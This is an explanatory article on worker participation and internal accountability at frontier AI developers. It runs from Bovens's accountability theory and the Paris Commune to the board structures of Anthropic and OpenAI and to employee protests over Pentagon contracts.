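# Worker participation and internal accountability at AI developers

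## What accountability requires, and where these proposals come from

Worker participation at AI developers means the ways workers can take part in, question or block company decisions. Internal accountability is narrower and concerns whether anyone inside a company can make its leaders explain what they did and face consequences for it. Both matter most at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Employees there may learn how a model behaved in a safety test, or what a customer wants it for, well before any regulator or journalist does, but they may still have no say in what the company does next.

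Proposals for worker participation and internal accountability at AI developers include petitions, unions, employee seats on the board, internal audit, delegates whom staff can dismiss, pay ceilings and open company records. Most of these are part of ordinary labour law or company practice. Dismissible delegates, pay ceilings and open records have a more radical origin in socialist writing about the Paris Commune, the revolutionary government that ran the city in 1871.

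### An actor and a forum

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens's study of the European Union's institutions, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is stricter than the loose use of the word to mean openness, responsiveness or good conduct in general. A forum can be a single person, such as a minister, or a body, such as a court or an audit office. It need not be the actor's superior. Courts, for example, judge officials they did not appoint.

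Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, and some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens includes them because without the possibility of a sanction, the actor is only supplying information. He counts informal consequences, such as a ruined reputation, and also the power to block or amend a decision. The forum does not have to impose the consequence itself. For example, an ombudsman can expose mismanagement, and parliament can then put pressure on the minister. By the same logic, a staff committee without the power to stop a product could still matter if it reports to a board that has that power.

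Under this definition, openness alone is not accountability, because publishing a document doesn't oblige anyone in particular to examine it. Participation isn't enough either, because Bovens treats consultation as input to a future decision, whereas accountability examines past conduct. He admits that the two can be hard to tell apart in practice, and this is especially true at an AI developer, where some decisions are irreversible. Once a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot recall the copies. The useful time for a forum's review is therefore after managers have decided and before they have acted.

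Suppose a company plans to release a new model on Monday. Nine of the fourteen people who tested it object because it sometimes gave usable help with breaking into computer networks, and because they had only a week to look for anything worse. Bovens's definition of accountability raises five questions about the company's decision.

1. Who must answer? It could be the chief executive who approved the release, or a product manager who can only pass complaints upwards.
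2. To whom? The candidates include the testers, an elected committee, the whole staff and the board.
3. With what information? The forum might see the full test records, a summary that managers wrote, or just the press release.
4. What can the forum decide? It might give an opinion, delay the release by thirty days or forbid it.
5. What follows if the company ignores the forum? Perhaps nothing. Perhaps the board must vote on the matter, an executive loses a bonus, or a court halts the release.

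If the chief executive takes questions at a company meeting, the right person has faced the right people, but the employees have seen only what management chose to show them and cannot decide anything. A committee with a veto but no access to the test records is hardly better off, because it cannot tell when to use the veto.

### Leaving and objecting

Employees who get no answer can still quit. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished exit, which means leaving an organisation, from voice, which means staying and trying to change it. Employees can leave without anyone's permission, but managers may never learn why they left. Employees who speak up can give their reasons, but doing so takes effort and can bring retaliation.

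A credible threat to leave gives weight to an objection. But when leaving is easy, the people who care most about an organisation's failings may go first, and those who remain complain less. Hirschman thought loyalty could keep such critics in the organisation for longer.

The nine testers could threaten to resign together. If the company cannot replace them before Monday, they may win their delay. If it can, the people most likely to object to the next release will be gone. Either way, their successors will have no right to an explanation, so resigning or threatening to resign can change one decision without making anyone accountable for the next.

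### The Paris Commune

The Paris Commune arose from France's defeat by Prussia. Dan La Botz (2021), in *Understanding the Paris Commune On its 150th Anniversary*, describes a city of almost two million people, about 70 percent of them wage-earners, at odds with a conservative national government that was soon based in Versailles. The wage-earners worked overwhelmingly in small shops, and fewer than a tenth of the shops had more than ten employees. The Commune began on 18 March 1871, Parisians elected its council on 26 March, and it lasted 72 days, until 28 May.

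Later socialists learned from Karl Marx's account of the Paris Commune in *The Civil War in France* (1871). Marx wrote that its councillors were "responsible and revocable at short terms", and that police, officials and judges were to be revocable too. Everyone in public service worked at "workman's wage", and the Commune "published its doings and sayings". Marx also described a plan for the whole country, in which local assemblies would send delegates to Paris. Constituents would bind each delegate with formal instructions and could remove the delegate at any time. He conceded that the Commune "had no time to develop" this plan.

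The Commune's own records are patchier than Marx's summary. A decree of 2 April, reprinted in Patrick Le Moal's *La Commune au jour le jour. Dimanche 2 avril 1871*, capped pay for employees of the communal services at 6,000 francs a year. Le Moal takes this to cover every public service, civil and military. The decree's stated reasons were that high salaries had turned senior posts into favours, and that a truly democratic republic could allow neither sinecures nor excessive pay. But the cap was still between six and seven times the average worker's wage, which was about 3 francs a day, or roughly 900 francs over a year of 300 working days.

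Recall was less well established. The Paris Commune's declaration to the French people of 19 April asserted the principle that every commune had a "permanent right of control and revocation" over its magistrates and officials. But Marx gives no instance of voters dismissing a councillor. In the removals he reports, the Commune itself dismissed generals and expelled a member who had got in under a false name.

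The Commune wavered on openness. On 2 April it decided to postpone publishing its minutes until the struggle with Versailles was over (Commune de Paris, *Séance du 2 avril 1871*). At the same sitting one member, Félix Pyat, complained that a newspaper was printing accurate reports of the debates every day, and asked for measures to stop it. The *Journal Officiel* began publishing the minutes in its 15 April issue, according to the translator's note to its *Debate in the Commune on the Hostages*, but they often break off where the assembly went into secret session. Marx's phrase therefore applies only to the Commune's last six weeks, and only in part.

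That May debate was also about who should answer to whom. The majority had given sweeping powers to a five-man Committee of Public Safety. Twenty-one members published a declaration calling this a dictatorship and demanding to answer to their own voters for their own acts. Their opponents replied that nobody had abdicated, because the Commune could revoke the committee at any time. Both sides accepted recall in principle, but they disagreed about whether voters could still hold councillors responsible for decisions the councillors had delegated. Any elected staff body with a small executive would face the same difficulty.

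The Commune dealt with the workplace itself only briefly. A decree of 16 April provided for workers to reopen workshops that their owners had abandoned, and Koubi (2021) notes that writers have often treated the decree as the origin of workers' self-management. The closest the Commune came to an employee director was at the arms-repair workshop in the Louvre. The employer stayed in charge there, but every fifteen days the workers elected one of their number to sit on the management board and pass on complaints.

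Troops from Versailles attacked on 2 April, the date on the pay decree and five days after the Commune's proclamation. The Commune didn't last long enough to show whether officials would leave for better pay, or whether the threat of recall improves delegates' judgement or merely makes them timid. La Botz faults Marx for passing over some of the Commune's serious problems. The episode is good evidence of what the Commune's supporters wanted, but there is very little evidence in it that their measures work.

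### Lenin on recall, pay and secrecy

Vladimir Lenin turned Marx's description into a general rule in *The State and Revolution*, which he wrote in August and September 1917 while hiding from Russia's Provisional Government. He proposed that all officials be elected, subject to recall and paid ordinary workmen's wages. He also made the recall provision stricter. Marx's English text has councillors "revocable at short terms", but in Lenin's quotation they are "revocable at any time". Under Lenin's version, delegates would have to keep voters' support continuously, because they could be removed before finishing even a short term.

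Lenin thought the scheme practicable because capitalism had reduced most state functions to "registration, filing, and checking", which any literate person could do. This premise fits an AI developer poorly, because few people have the expertise to judge whether a model is safe to release. Lenin also held that recall and equal pay acquired their full meaning only as private ownership gave way to social ownership, and Marx wrote that without the economic emancipation of labour the Commune's constitution would have been "an impossibility and a delusion". Anyone who proposes recall and equal pay for a company with shareholders therefore needs a separate argument for why they would work there.

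Soviet Russia tried a version of the pay rule. From 1920 it limited the salaries of Communist Party members in executive posts to those of highly skilled industrial workers. Officials got round the limit with benefits in kind, and the party leadership abolished it by a secret resolution in 1932.

In *The Impending Catastrophe and How to Combat It*, a pamphlet of October 1917, Lenin called the abolition of commercial secrecy "the very key to all control". He wanted a law that would compel large firms to give the fullest possible accounts and would let any sufficiently large group of citizens, say 1,000 or 10,000 voters, examine all of a firm's records.

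Lenin's opponents answered that private firms in a market cannot survive with open books. He granted this for peasants and craftsmen, but argued that hundreds of people already know about a large firm's operations, so secrecy there mostly protects profits and fraud. He thought the accounts that companies had to publish didn't help, because companies compiled them to mislead. He also argued that most large firms were working on government contracts during the war, so the public had a claim to know where its money went. Earlier that year, in *How the Capitalists Conceal Their Profits*, Lenin (1917) had demanded that firms open their books to the trade unions. He based his case on figures from a bank employee, who would now count as a whistleblower, showing how official reports hid profits.

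Lenin's core argument, that a forum cannot judge managers if it sees only what they select, still holds. But he was writing about profits and contracts, and his penalties for concealment were confiscation and shooting. He did not consider records that would be dangerous if outsiders obtained them, such as model weights or a working method of attacking a computer network.

### Workers' councils and works councils

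Workers' councils and works councils have similar names but different political origins. In socialist and council-communist thought, a workers' council is an elected assembly of workers that runs the enterprise or the state, as many revolutionaries hoped the Russian soviets of 1917 would do. A works council, of the kind that spread through western Europe after the Second World War, is a body that a company's employees elect under labour law. It has the right to be informed and consulted and, on some subjects, to withhold consent, but owners and managers still run the firm.

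In the invented case, a workers' council would itself decide whether to release the model on Monday. If its country's law covered such a decision, a works council would hear of the plan, question it and perhaps delay it. In Bovens's terms, the works council is a forum and management is the actor. A workers' council that governs is the actor, so somebody else must hold it to account. This is why its advocates care so much about the power to recall its members.

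The Commune's council was neither of these, because its members represented city wards and were elected by male residents, whatever their trade or employer. Employee votes, by contrast, leave open whether the people who build a technology are the right ones to judge it on behalf of everyone who has to live with it.

### Who works at an AI developer

Workers at an AI developer have very different stakes. Researchers and engineers train the models and run many of the tests. They are scarce and rivals recruit them, so threatening to leave gives them some leverage. But equity, meaning shares or rights to shares, often makes up a large part of their pay, so they have a stake in the company's share price, and a delayed release may cost them money.

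Other employees work in policy, law, security, operations, sales or support. Some also hold equity, but usually less of it, and most are easier to replace. They can know things that researchers do not, such as the terms of a contract or the number of user complaints.

Contractors also label data, write sample answers and rate a model's replies to help the developer train it to give better ones. Many work for an outside supplier or as freelancers, sometimes without knowing which company will use the results. They seldom hold equity, and the developer can end the arrangement by ordering less work. A ballot of employees on the Monday release would probably leave them out, although some of them may have read more of the model's answers than any employee has.

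## Who controls AI developers now

No one at an AI developer has to follow the result of a staff vote. Under US company law, which governs most frontier developers, shareholders elect the board of directors, which oversees the business and can dismiss the chief executive. Whether anyone could stop the hypothetical Monday release over the chief executive's objection therefore depends on who picks the directors. At most of these companies, a few founders pick some or all of them.

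### Founders with extra votes

Founders usually keep control by issuing more than one class of share. At Alphabet, which owns Google and Google DeepMind, Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold shares that carry ten votes each, and together they have just over half of all votes. In 2025, Mark Zuckerberg held about 13 percent of Meta's shares but had about 61 percent of the votes. SpaceX has owned Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, since February 2026, and its stock market listing concentrated power in Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

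Musk and Zuckerberg are also the chief executives of their companies. Their boards can legally dismiss them, but any directors who tried could lose their seats at the next board election. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is in a weaker position because Page and Brin could elect a board that would replace him.

Other shareholders can object, but the founders can outvote them. The Straits Times recounts that Meta pushed back for years against activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and that in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it. Courts offer shareholders little help. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder argued that directors should consider the harm Meta did to its shareholders' other investments. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the claim because directors of a conventional corporation owe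 their duty to shareholders as owners of that one company.

Changing the voting rules after a company goes public carries more legal risk. In October 2026 Meta announced a dividend of non-voting shares to preserve Zuckerberg's control, and a shareholder challenged it in court within a week. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) predicts that Meta will fare better than Cloudflare because Meta's charter already provided for Zuckerberg's votes, whereas Cloudflare's founders tried to add similar control seven years after listing.

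### DeepMind's ethics board

When Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders made an ethics board a condition of the sale. Google never published the members' names. Hal Hodson reported in the magazine *1843* in 2019 that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. It would have given the board, rather than Google, control of any artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people can) that DeepMind built.

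The board achieved very little. According to Parmy Olson's book *Supremacy* (2024), it met once, in 2015, at SpaceX. The founders then looked for a different legal form. One of them, Mustafa Suleyman, describes in *The Coming Wave* (2023) a plan for a "global interest company", which would have had an independent board of trustees as well as a board of directors.

Google and DeepMind negotiated for years. In May 2021 Olson reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had told staff the talks were over. A group of mostly senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research instead. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group.

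Google owned all of DeepMind's shares throughout and covered its losses, which came to £477 million in 2019. If the ethics agreement was legally binding, only Google and DeepMind, its subsidiary, could have enforced it. Employees and the public had never seen its terms, so they could not insist on them. The founders could threaten to leave, but they had no vote to block Google's decision.

### Public benefit corporations

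Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their missions into their corporate charters. Both are public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity", the wording Willison (2026) found in its charter documents up to 2024. The 2021 version referred to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement".

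The law mainly permits directors to put other interests ahead of profit. If Anthropic's board held back a profitable model and shareholders sued, the board could answer that the law required it to weigh other interests. But if it released the model, it could say that people would benefit from having it sooner. Experts who spoke to the Associated Press thought the design left Anthropic wide latitude to decide what counts as a social benefit, according to Infobae's *Los siete fundadores de Anthropic tendrán la mitad de los votos* (2026).

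Very few people can sue a board for failing to balance the interests it must consider. Delaware lets shareholders bring such a suit only if they own at least 2 percent of the company. For a listed company, the threshold is $2 million in shares if that is less. At $78, the top of the price range for Anthropic's initial public offering, $2 million buys about 26,000 shares. A group of long-serving employees could plausibly own that many together, but users, contractors and the public have no claim. Winning would still be hard, because the law protects any informed and disinterested decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve.

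A company can also give up its benefit corporation status. Since 2020 Delaware has required only an ordinary majority of shareholders' votes for this, unless the company's charter requires more. Musk's xAI began as a benefit corporation in Nevada, which has a similar law. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had dropped the status by May 2024.

### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. According to its prospectus (Form S-1), control is divided between an independent trust and seven co-founders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, who is president and chairs the board.

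The founders' power comes from a single Class F share. It has no claim on profits but carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many ordinary shares the company issues. Founder LLC holds the share, and each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use it. Any four can therefore decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If the founders cannot agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the other shareholders' votes, according to The Legal 500.

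This is far more power than the founders' own shares would give them. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* cites prospectus figures showing that the founders together held about 1.7 billion ordinary shares in September 2026, counting some options and other share awards. According to Infobae, 847 million shares are 5 percent of the company, so the founders held roughly a tenth.

The founders' control has no end date, but it lapses if fewer than three of the seven remain in Founder LLC. The votes then pass to ordinary shareholders. An earlier Business Standard report, *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), said at least three founders would also have to keep a minimum number of shares. If only three were left, two of them could still direct a majority of the votes.

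The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a different special share, Class T, which it cannot sell. It is supposed to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic and with experience in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. They serve one-year terms and elect their successors. The Class T share lets them elect and remove four of the seven directors, and the founders' votes decide the other three.

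The trust can fill or vacate only three of its four seats on its own. For the fourth, it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the Associated Press expects the founders to control, and if the company and the trust disagree, employees vote through a special class of shares. Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on that committee, but it exempts companies with a controlling shareholder, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains.

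If the trustees lost confidence in Dario Amodei, only the board could dismiss him. The trustees could fill three board seats with people who shared their view. If the founders' three directors supported him, the seventh director would have the deciding vote. The trustees could replace that director over the founders' objection only if the employees backed them.

Stopping the Monday release would be harder, because the board might never vote on it. The trust has no say in daily management or strategy. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, said he had seen no explicit requirement that release decisions go to the board (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). If the directors split evenly on whether to intervene, management could presumably go ahead.

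### Changing or overriding the trust

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could, by design, change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

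Outsiders cannot check how high the threshold for overriding the trust is, because the trust agreement is not public. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026), a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, examined the company's charter as it stood just before the flotation and found no override provision. The charter allowed the company to convert the Class T share into ordinary stock only if the trust agreed. Any way of dismantling the trust without its consent must therefore be in the unpublished agreement.

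Large investors now have less say in general votes, because Google and Amazon receive shares without voting rights in them. Before the flotation, the obvious worry was that these investors would override the trust. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if employees side with them. If so, the managers the trust is supposed to oversee are the people most likely to override it.

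Under Delaware law, the board must propose a charter amendment and shareholders must approve it. The founders can block any amendment with their 50.1 percent, but they cannot be sure the board will propose one they want, because the trust elects most of the directors. KSL notes that directors would still have to follow the charter's public-benefit provisions if the Class T share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission.

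The trust agreement limits who can enforce its terms in court. Anthropic can, and so can groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The public cannot, even though the trust is meant to serve humanity's long-term interests.

### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI has a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, in place of a trust like Anthropic's. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later added a commercial arm to raise money. In October 2025 it recapitalised that arm as a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, which the Foundation controls. The Foundation holds about 26 percent of the shares but can appoint and remove every director, as Stokel-Walker reports. It therefore doesn't need the consent of investors or staff to install a board willing to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman.

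To settle these terms, OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. State attorneys general in the United States supervise charities and can go to court to protect charitable assets. The two attorneys general agreed not to object, on several conditions.

- On safety and security questions, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' returns.
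- The company has to give notice before it makes significant changes to its governance.
- The Foundation keeps a safety committee that can halt a model's release.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors had to be people with no seat on the company's board.

The last condition dealt with the overlap between the two boards. When the new structure took effect, every Foundation director except the computer scientist Zico Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board, including Altman. In September 2026 the Foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who attends the company's board meetings as an observer without a vote. Most of the people who are supposed to judge OpenAI Group's decisions had therefore taken part in making them. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, considers the settlement better than earlier proposals that would have left the charity mainly giving out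 grants. But she told Stokel-Walker that, for directors who serve on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

OpenAI's mission is more enforceable than Anthropic's because the attorneys general have standing over OpenAI that no public official has over Anthropic, which was never a charity. But officials can relax the terms they set. Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask for changes to the 2025 agreement if its structure made it difficult to go public.

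The table sets out who holds each power at the American developers.

| | Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing directors | Founders or dominant shareholder | Trust for four seats, one of them with conditions; founders for three | Foundation, for every seat |
| Dismissing the chief executive | The board | The board | OpenAI Group's board |
| Changing the rules | The board and the controlling shareholders | The board and the founders; founders and employees may be able to overrule the trust | The board and shareholders, after notice to the attorneys general |
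| Suing over the mission | Nobody, as none has a binding public mission | Shareholders above the legal threshold | The attorneys general, and shareholders above the threshold |

Two leading developers outside the United States, Mistral AI and DeepSeek, have more ordinary owners. Mistral, in Paris, is a type of private company whose founders and investors can write most of its governance rules. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral in September 2025 and received about 11 percent of the company and a seat on its strategic committee. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, was the controlling shareholder in early 2025, according to Chinese corporate records. Neither company had announced an independent body with power over its board. The main outside check on DeepSeek is the Chinese state, which requires developers to pass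 a security assessment before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public.

### Whether a protected mission restrains managers

The case for these structures starts from the weakness of regulation. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the outside lawyers who drafted the trust explained that Anthropic's founders expected AI to become immensely powerful while the companies developing it faced few limits. A board that answered only to investors would find it hard to give up revenue for safety. Anthropic's prospectus warns shareholders that the company may delay or abandon opportunities for its mission, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the stock lower as a result.

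The founders' share partly fits this argument, because without it public investors would have gained most of the votes on general matters and might have pressed for faster releases. Seven people also share control, while SpaceX and Meta are each controlled by one person.

But limiting investors' power does not make managers accountable to anyone. Anthropic's seven founders run the company, and the Class F share protects them from all shareholders, including any who think the company is being reckless. The Legal 500 compared successive drafts of the prospectus and found that the first had no founder share and left control with the trust. The founders gained their votes when the trust was already in place, and the final structure leaves management freer than the first draft would have.

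Critics also doubt the trustees' independence. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and Frazier called choosing five people for such a task "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". One trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become an Anthropic executive, and only three trustees remained by August 2026, according to *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026). Thezvi regards the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

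So far the trust has used its power to appoint directors. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees had become a majority of the board. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston records that one of them, Jay Kreps, left in May, which ended that majority. In October, loops still listed one of the trust's seats as vacant. That left three directors appointed by the trust and three others, and the charter at the time allowed the chief executive to break a tie. There is no public record of the trust removing a director or forcing a change in a model's release.

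That record is hard to interpret. Managers may drop plans they expect the trust's directors to oppose, which outsiders would never hear about, or the trustees may never have opposed anything. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, expects the IPO to bring more disclosure because investors and regulators will ask questions. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, thinks the real test will come when pursuing the public benefit becomes expensive, for instance if Anthropic begins losing customers to Chinese open models that answer almost any request.

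In November 2023, under OpenAI's earlier rules, its nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, but investors and staff forced his return within days. Anthropic's clients and investors asked its general counsel at the time, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there, and he told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. A company spokesperson confirmed in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that Anthropic's trust had no power to dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's directors did have that power, but they could not make the dismissal last when employees, who had no formal vote, threatened to leave.

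## Petitions, resignations and refusal to work

OpenAI's employees could help force Altman's return in 2023 because investors saw that the company would be worth far less without them. Staff who lack formal rights usually depend on this kind of power. Few people have trained a frontier model, and even an experienced replacement needs time to learn how a particular company does it. Lovely notes in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that this scarcity lets some researchers get billion-dollar pay packages.

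A public dispute can also damage a company's reputation, which can put off recruits who care about its mission, send customers to a rival or bring questions from lawmakers. *Google DeepMind workers vote to unionise after classified Pentagon AI deal* (Stan, 2026) argues that if enough senior researchers left over a contract, or credibly threatened to, Google could lose more than the contract was worth, but that this depends on whether they are irreplaceable. When every developer is hiring, a researcher can easily find another job, and the company can recruit a successor from its rivals.

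None of this obliges managers to answer. In early 2026 Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote a 25-page proposal for limits on a military contract that Google was negotiating, with draft clauses and ways to oversee them. He sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Turner writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that they never got back to him.

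### Seven protests compared

The table compares seven protests since 2018, most of them about military work.

| Protest | Demand | Participants | Company response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, Google, 2018 | Stop analysing drone footage for the Pentagon | About 4,000 signers; several resignations | Resisted, then gave way | Google did not renew the contract |
| Project Nimbus, Google, 2024 | End a cloud contract with Israel's government | Dozens of protesters | Dismissed about 50 people | The contract continued |
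| Joint letter, Google and OpenAI, February 2026 | Refuse to allow mass surveillance and autonomous killing | About 1,000 signers | OpenAI signed with the Pentagon, then amended its terms | Both companies now supply classified networks |
| Letter to Sundar Pichai, Google, April 2026 | Refuse all classified work | Over 600 signers, later about 1,000 | Signed with the Pentagon and defended the decision | The agreement went ahead |
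| Letter from staff of several developers, July 2026 | Create tools to slow automated AI development | Over 1,300 signers | OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training | Both reportedly went on developing stronger models |
| Jacob Coxon's resignation, Anthropic, September 2026 | Slow the race to superintelligence | One, followed by two more resignations | Promised continued testing | Calls for action in Congress |
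| Sofia Liguori's resignation, Google DeepMind, October 2026 | Stop military work | One, amid several similar departures | Pointed to its review process | No announced change |

Employees' clearest win was over Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used Google's AI to analyse drone surveillance footage for targeting. Roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against it and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. However, Palantir took over the work, as Lovely notes, so the protest did not deprive the Pentagon of the technology.

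Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government. In April 2024 employees who opposed the contract held sit-ins at Google offices. Google first dismissed 28 people, the number Stan gives, and later dismissed more, bringing the total to the 50 that Lovely gives. A sit-in is easier to punish than a petition, since it disrupts an office and identifies everyone who takes part. Even so, other staff could see from the dismissals that they might lose their jobs for protesting openly.

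### The letters of 2026

The 2026 dispute began when the Pentagon asked AI developers to allow "all lawful uses" of their models. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

While the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to give way, employees of Google and OpenAI published a joint letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked both companies to hold to the same limits as Anthropic. The letter was an attempt to solve a coordination problem. A company that expects its rivals to accept the Pentagon's terms has a reason to accept them first, even if they would all rather refuse. The signers argued that this pressure "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

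On 27 February, Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 200 signatures on the open letter. Later that day the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation the government had previously used only against companies tied to foreign adversaries. Within hours OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* later put the number of signatories at almost a thousand, most of them from Google. The Decoder reported that more than 100 of Google's AI staff separately wrote to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to ask for the same limits.

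Within days, Altman told staff that the company "shouldn't have rushed", and OpenAI renegotiated the agreement to prohibit intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. The new terms did not deal with autonomous weapons. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) describes criticism from employees and from customers, who had sent Anthropic's chatbot to the top of Apple's App Store. It is hard to say which group persuaded Altman. Some staff also wanted independent lawyers to read the whole contract and report back to them. That would have been closer to accountability than the concession was, because employees could have checked what management told them.

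Despite the concession, Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned over how the company had handled the agreement, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026).

At Google, the April letter went further than the joint letter and asked Pichai to refuse classified work altogether. The signers reasoned that Google could not see how anyone used its models on a classified network, so a promise about acceptable uses would be worth little. They included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, according to Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’*. Google signed a contract within days. Turner learned of it from a group chat at 11:45 p.m., and a colleague said that many staff still didn't know about it in May.

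### Why Maven ended differently

The simplest explanation is financial. Stan argues that Google could afford to lose Maven because it brought in a few million dollars and Google relied on advertising for its income. She estimates the classified AI market in 2026 at tens of billions of dollars.

Another possible explanation is that rival suppliers were ready to take Google's place in 2026, when OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had all agreed to similar terms. The 2018 case weakens this explanation, because Google withdrew from Maven even though Palantir was willing to take it over. By 2026, however, the companies accepting the work included Google's direct competitors in AI, so managers could argue that refusing would put Google behind them.

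Government pressure had grown, because after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, any company that refused could expect retaliation. Anthropic refused despite the pressure, so pressure alone did not decide whether a company complied. But Anthropic's chief executive wanted to refuse, whereas Google's staff were trying to change their managers' minds.

Google's managers had also become more determined before the Pentagon applied this pressure. They dismissed the Nimbus protesters in 2024 and dropped the pledge on weapons and surveillance from the company's principles in February 2025. An engineer who had resigned over Maven told Nolan (*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026) that Google also closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after that protest. She thought layoffs had weakened staff further. During the 2026 dispute, management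 told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military.

The protest was also much smaller. About 5 percent of Alphabet's roughly 85,000 employees signed the Maven petition. The workforce has more than doubled since, so a thousand signatures in 2026 represented about half of one percent. Management's resolve may partly explain the smaller share. Some employees may not have heard of the letter, and some who agreed with it may have been afraid to sign after the Nimbus dismissals.

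Staff succeeded once and failed once, and every factor was less favourable to them the second time, so nobody can say how much each factor contributed. A protest by 10,000 Google employees in 2026 might have stopped the agreement, or management might have gone ahead anyway. The Nimbus case suggests that Google had stopped giving way to protest before the Pentagon turned against Anthropic. But Nimbus was also a large contract with a rival supplier already in place, so it doesn't show whether management held firm out of resolve or because of the money.

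Around the time Google signed the classified agreement, it withdrew from a $100 million competition to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Stan. The public doesn't know whether staff opinion influenced that review.

### Leaving, and threatening to leave

Because an employee can resign only once, a credible threat to leave may achieve more than leaving. Turner therefore concentrated on Jeff Dean, Google's thirtieth employee and a leader of its Gemini models. Dean had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and in 2026 he signed a court brief backing Anthropic. Turner asked him over lunch to threaten to leave if Google signed the Pentagon agreement.

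Turner believes such a threat could have stopped the agreement. He guesses that Dean never made one, because the contract contained no binding limits. However, Dean may have argued in private and lost. Turner concludes that people who sign a pledge and then stay silent teach managers to ignore the next one. He left on 9 June.

Dean left in August to found a company with other senior researchers. Pichai tried over several meetings to keep them, according to a later note in the longer version of Turner's essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). The note acknowledges that no public information connects the departure to the Pentagon. Pichai's efforts suggest that Dean had leverage in the spring, but don't show that it would have been enough.

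Sofia Liguori joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electricity grids, and later objected to Google's contracts with the Israeli and US militaries. The day after the Pentagon agreement became known, she stopped work by combining sick leave with holiday. Biddle (2026) calls this a personal "sick-out" in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. She resigned in October with a letter urging colleagues to "stay human".

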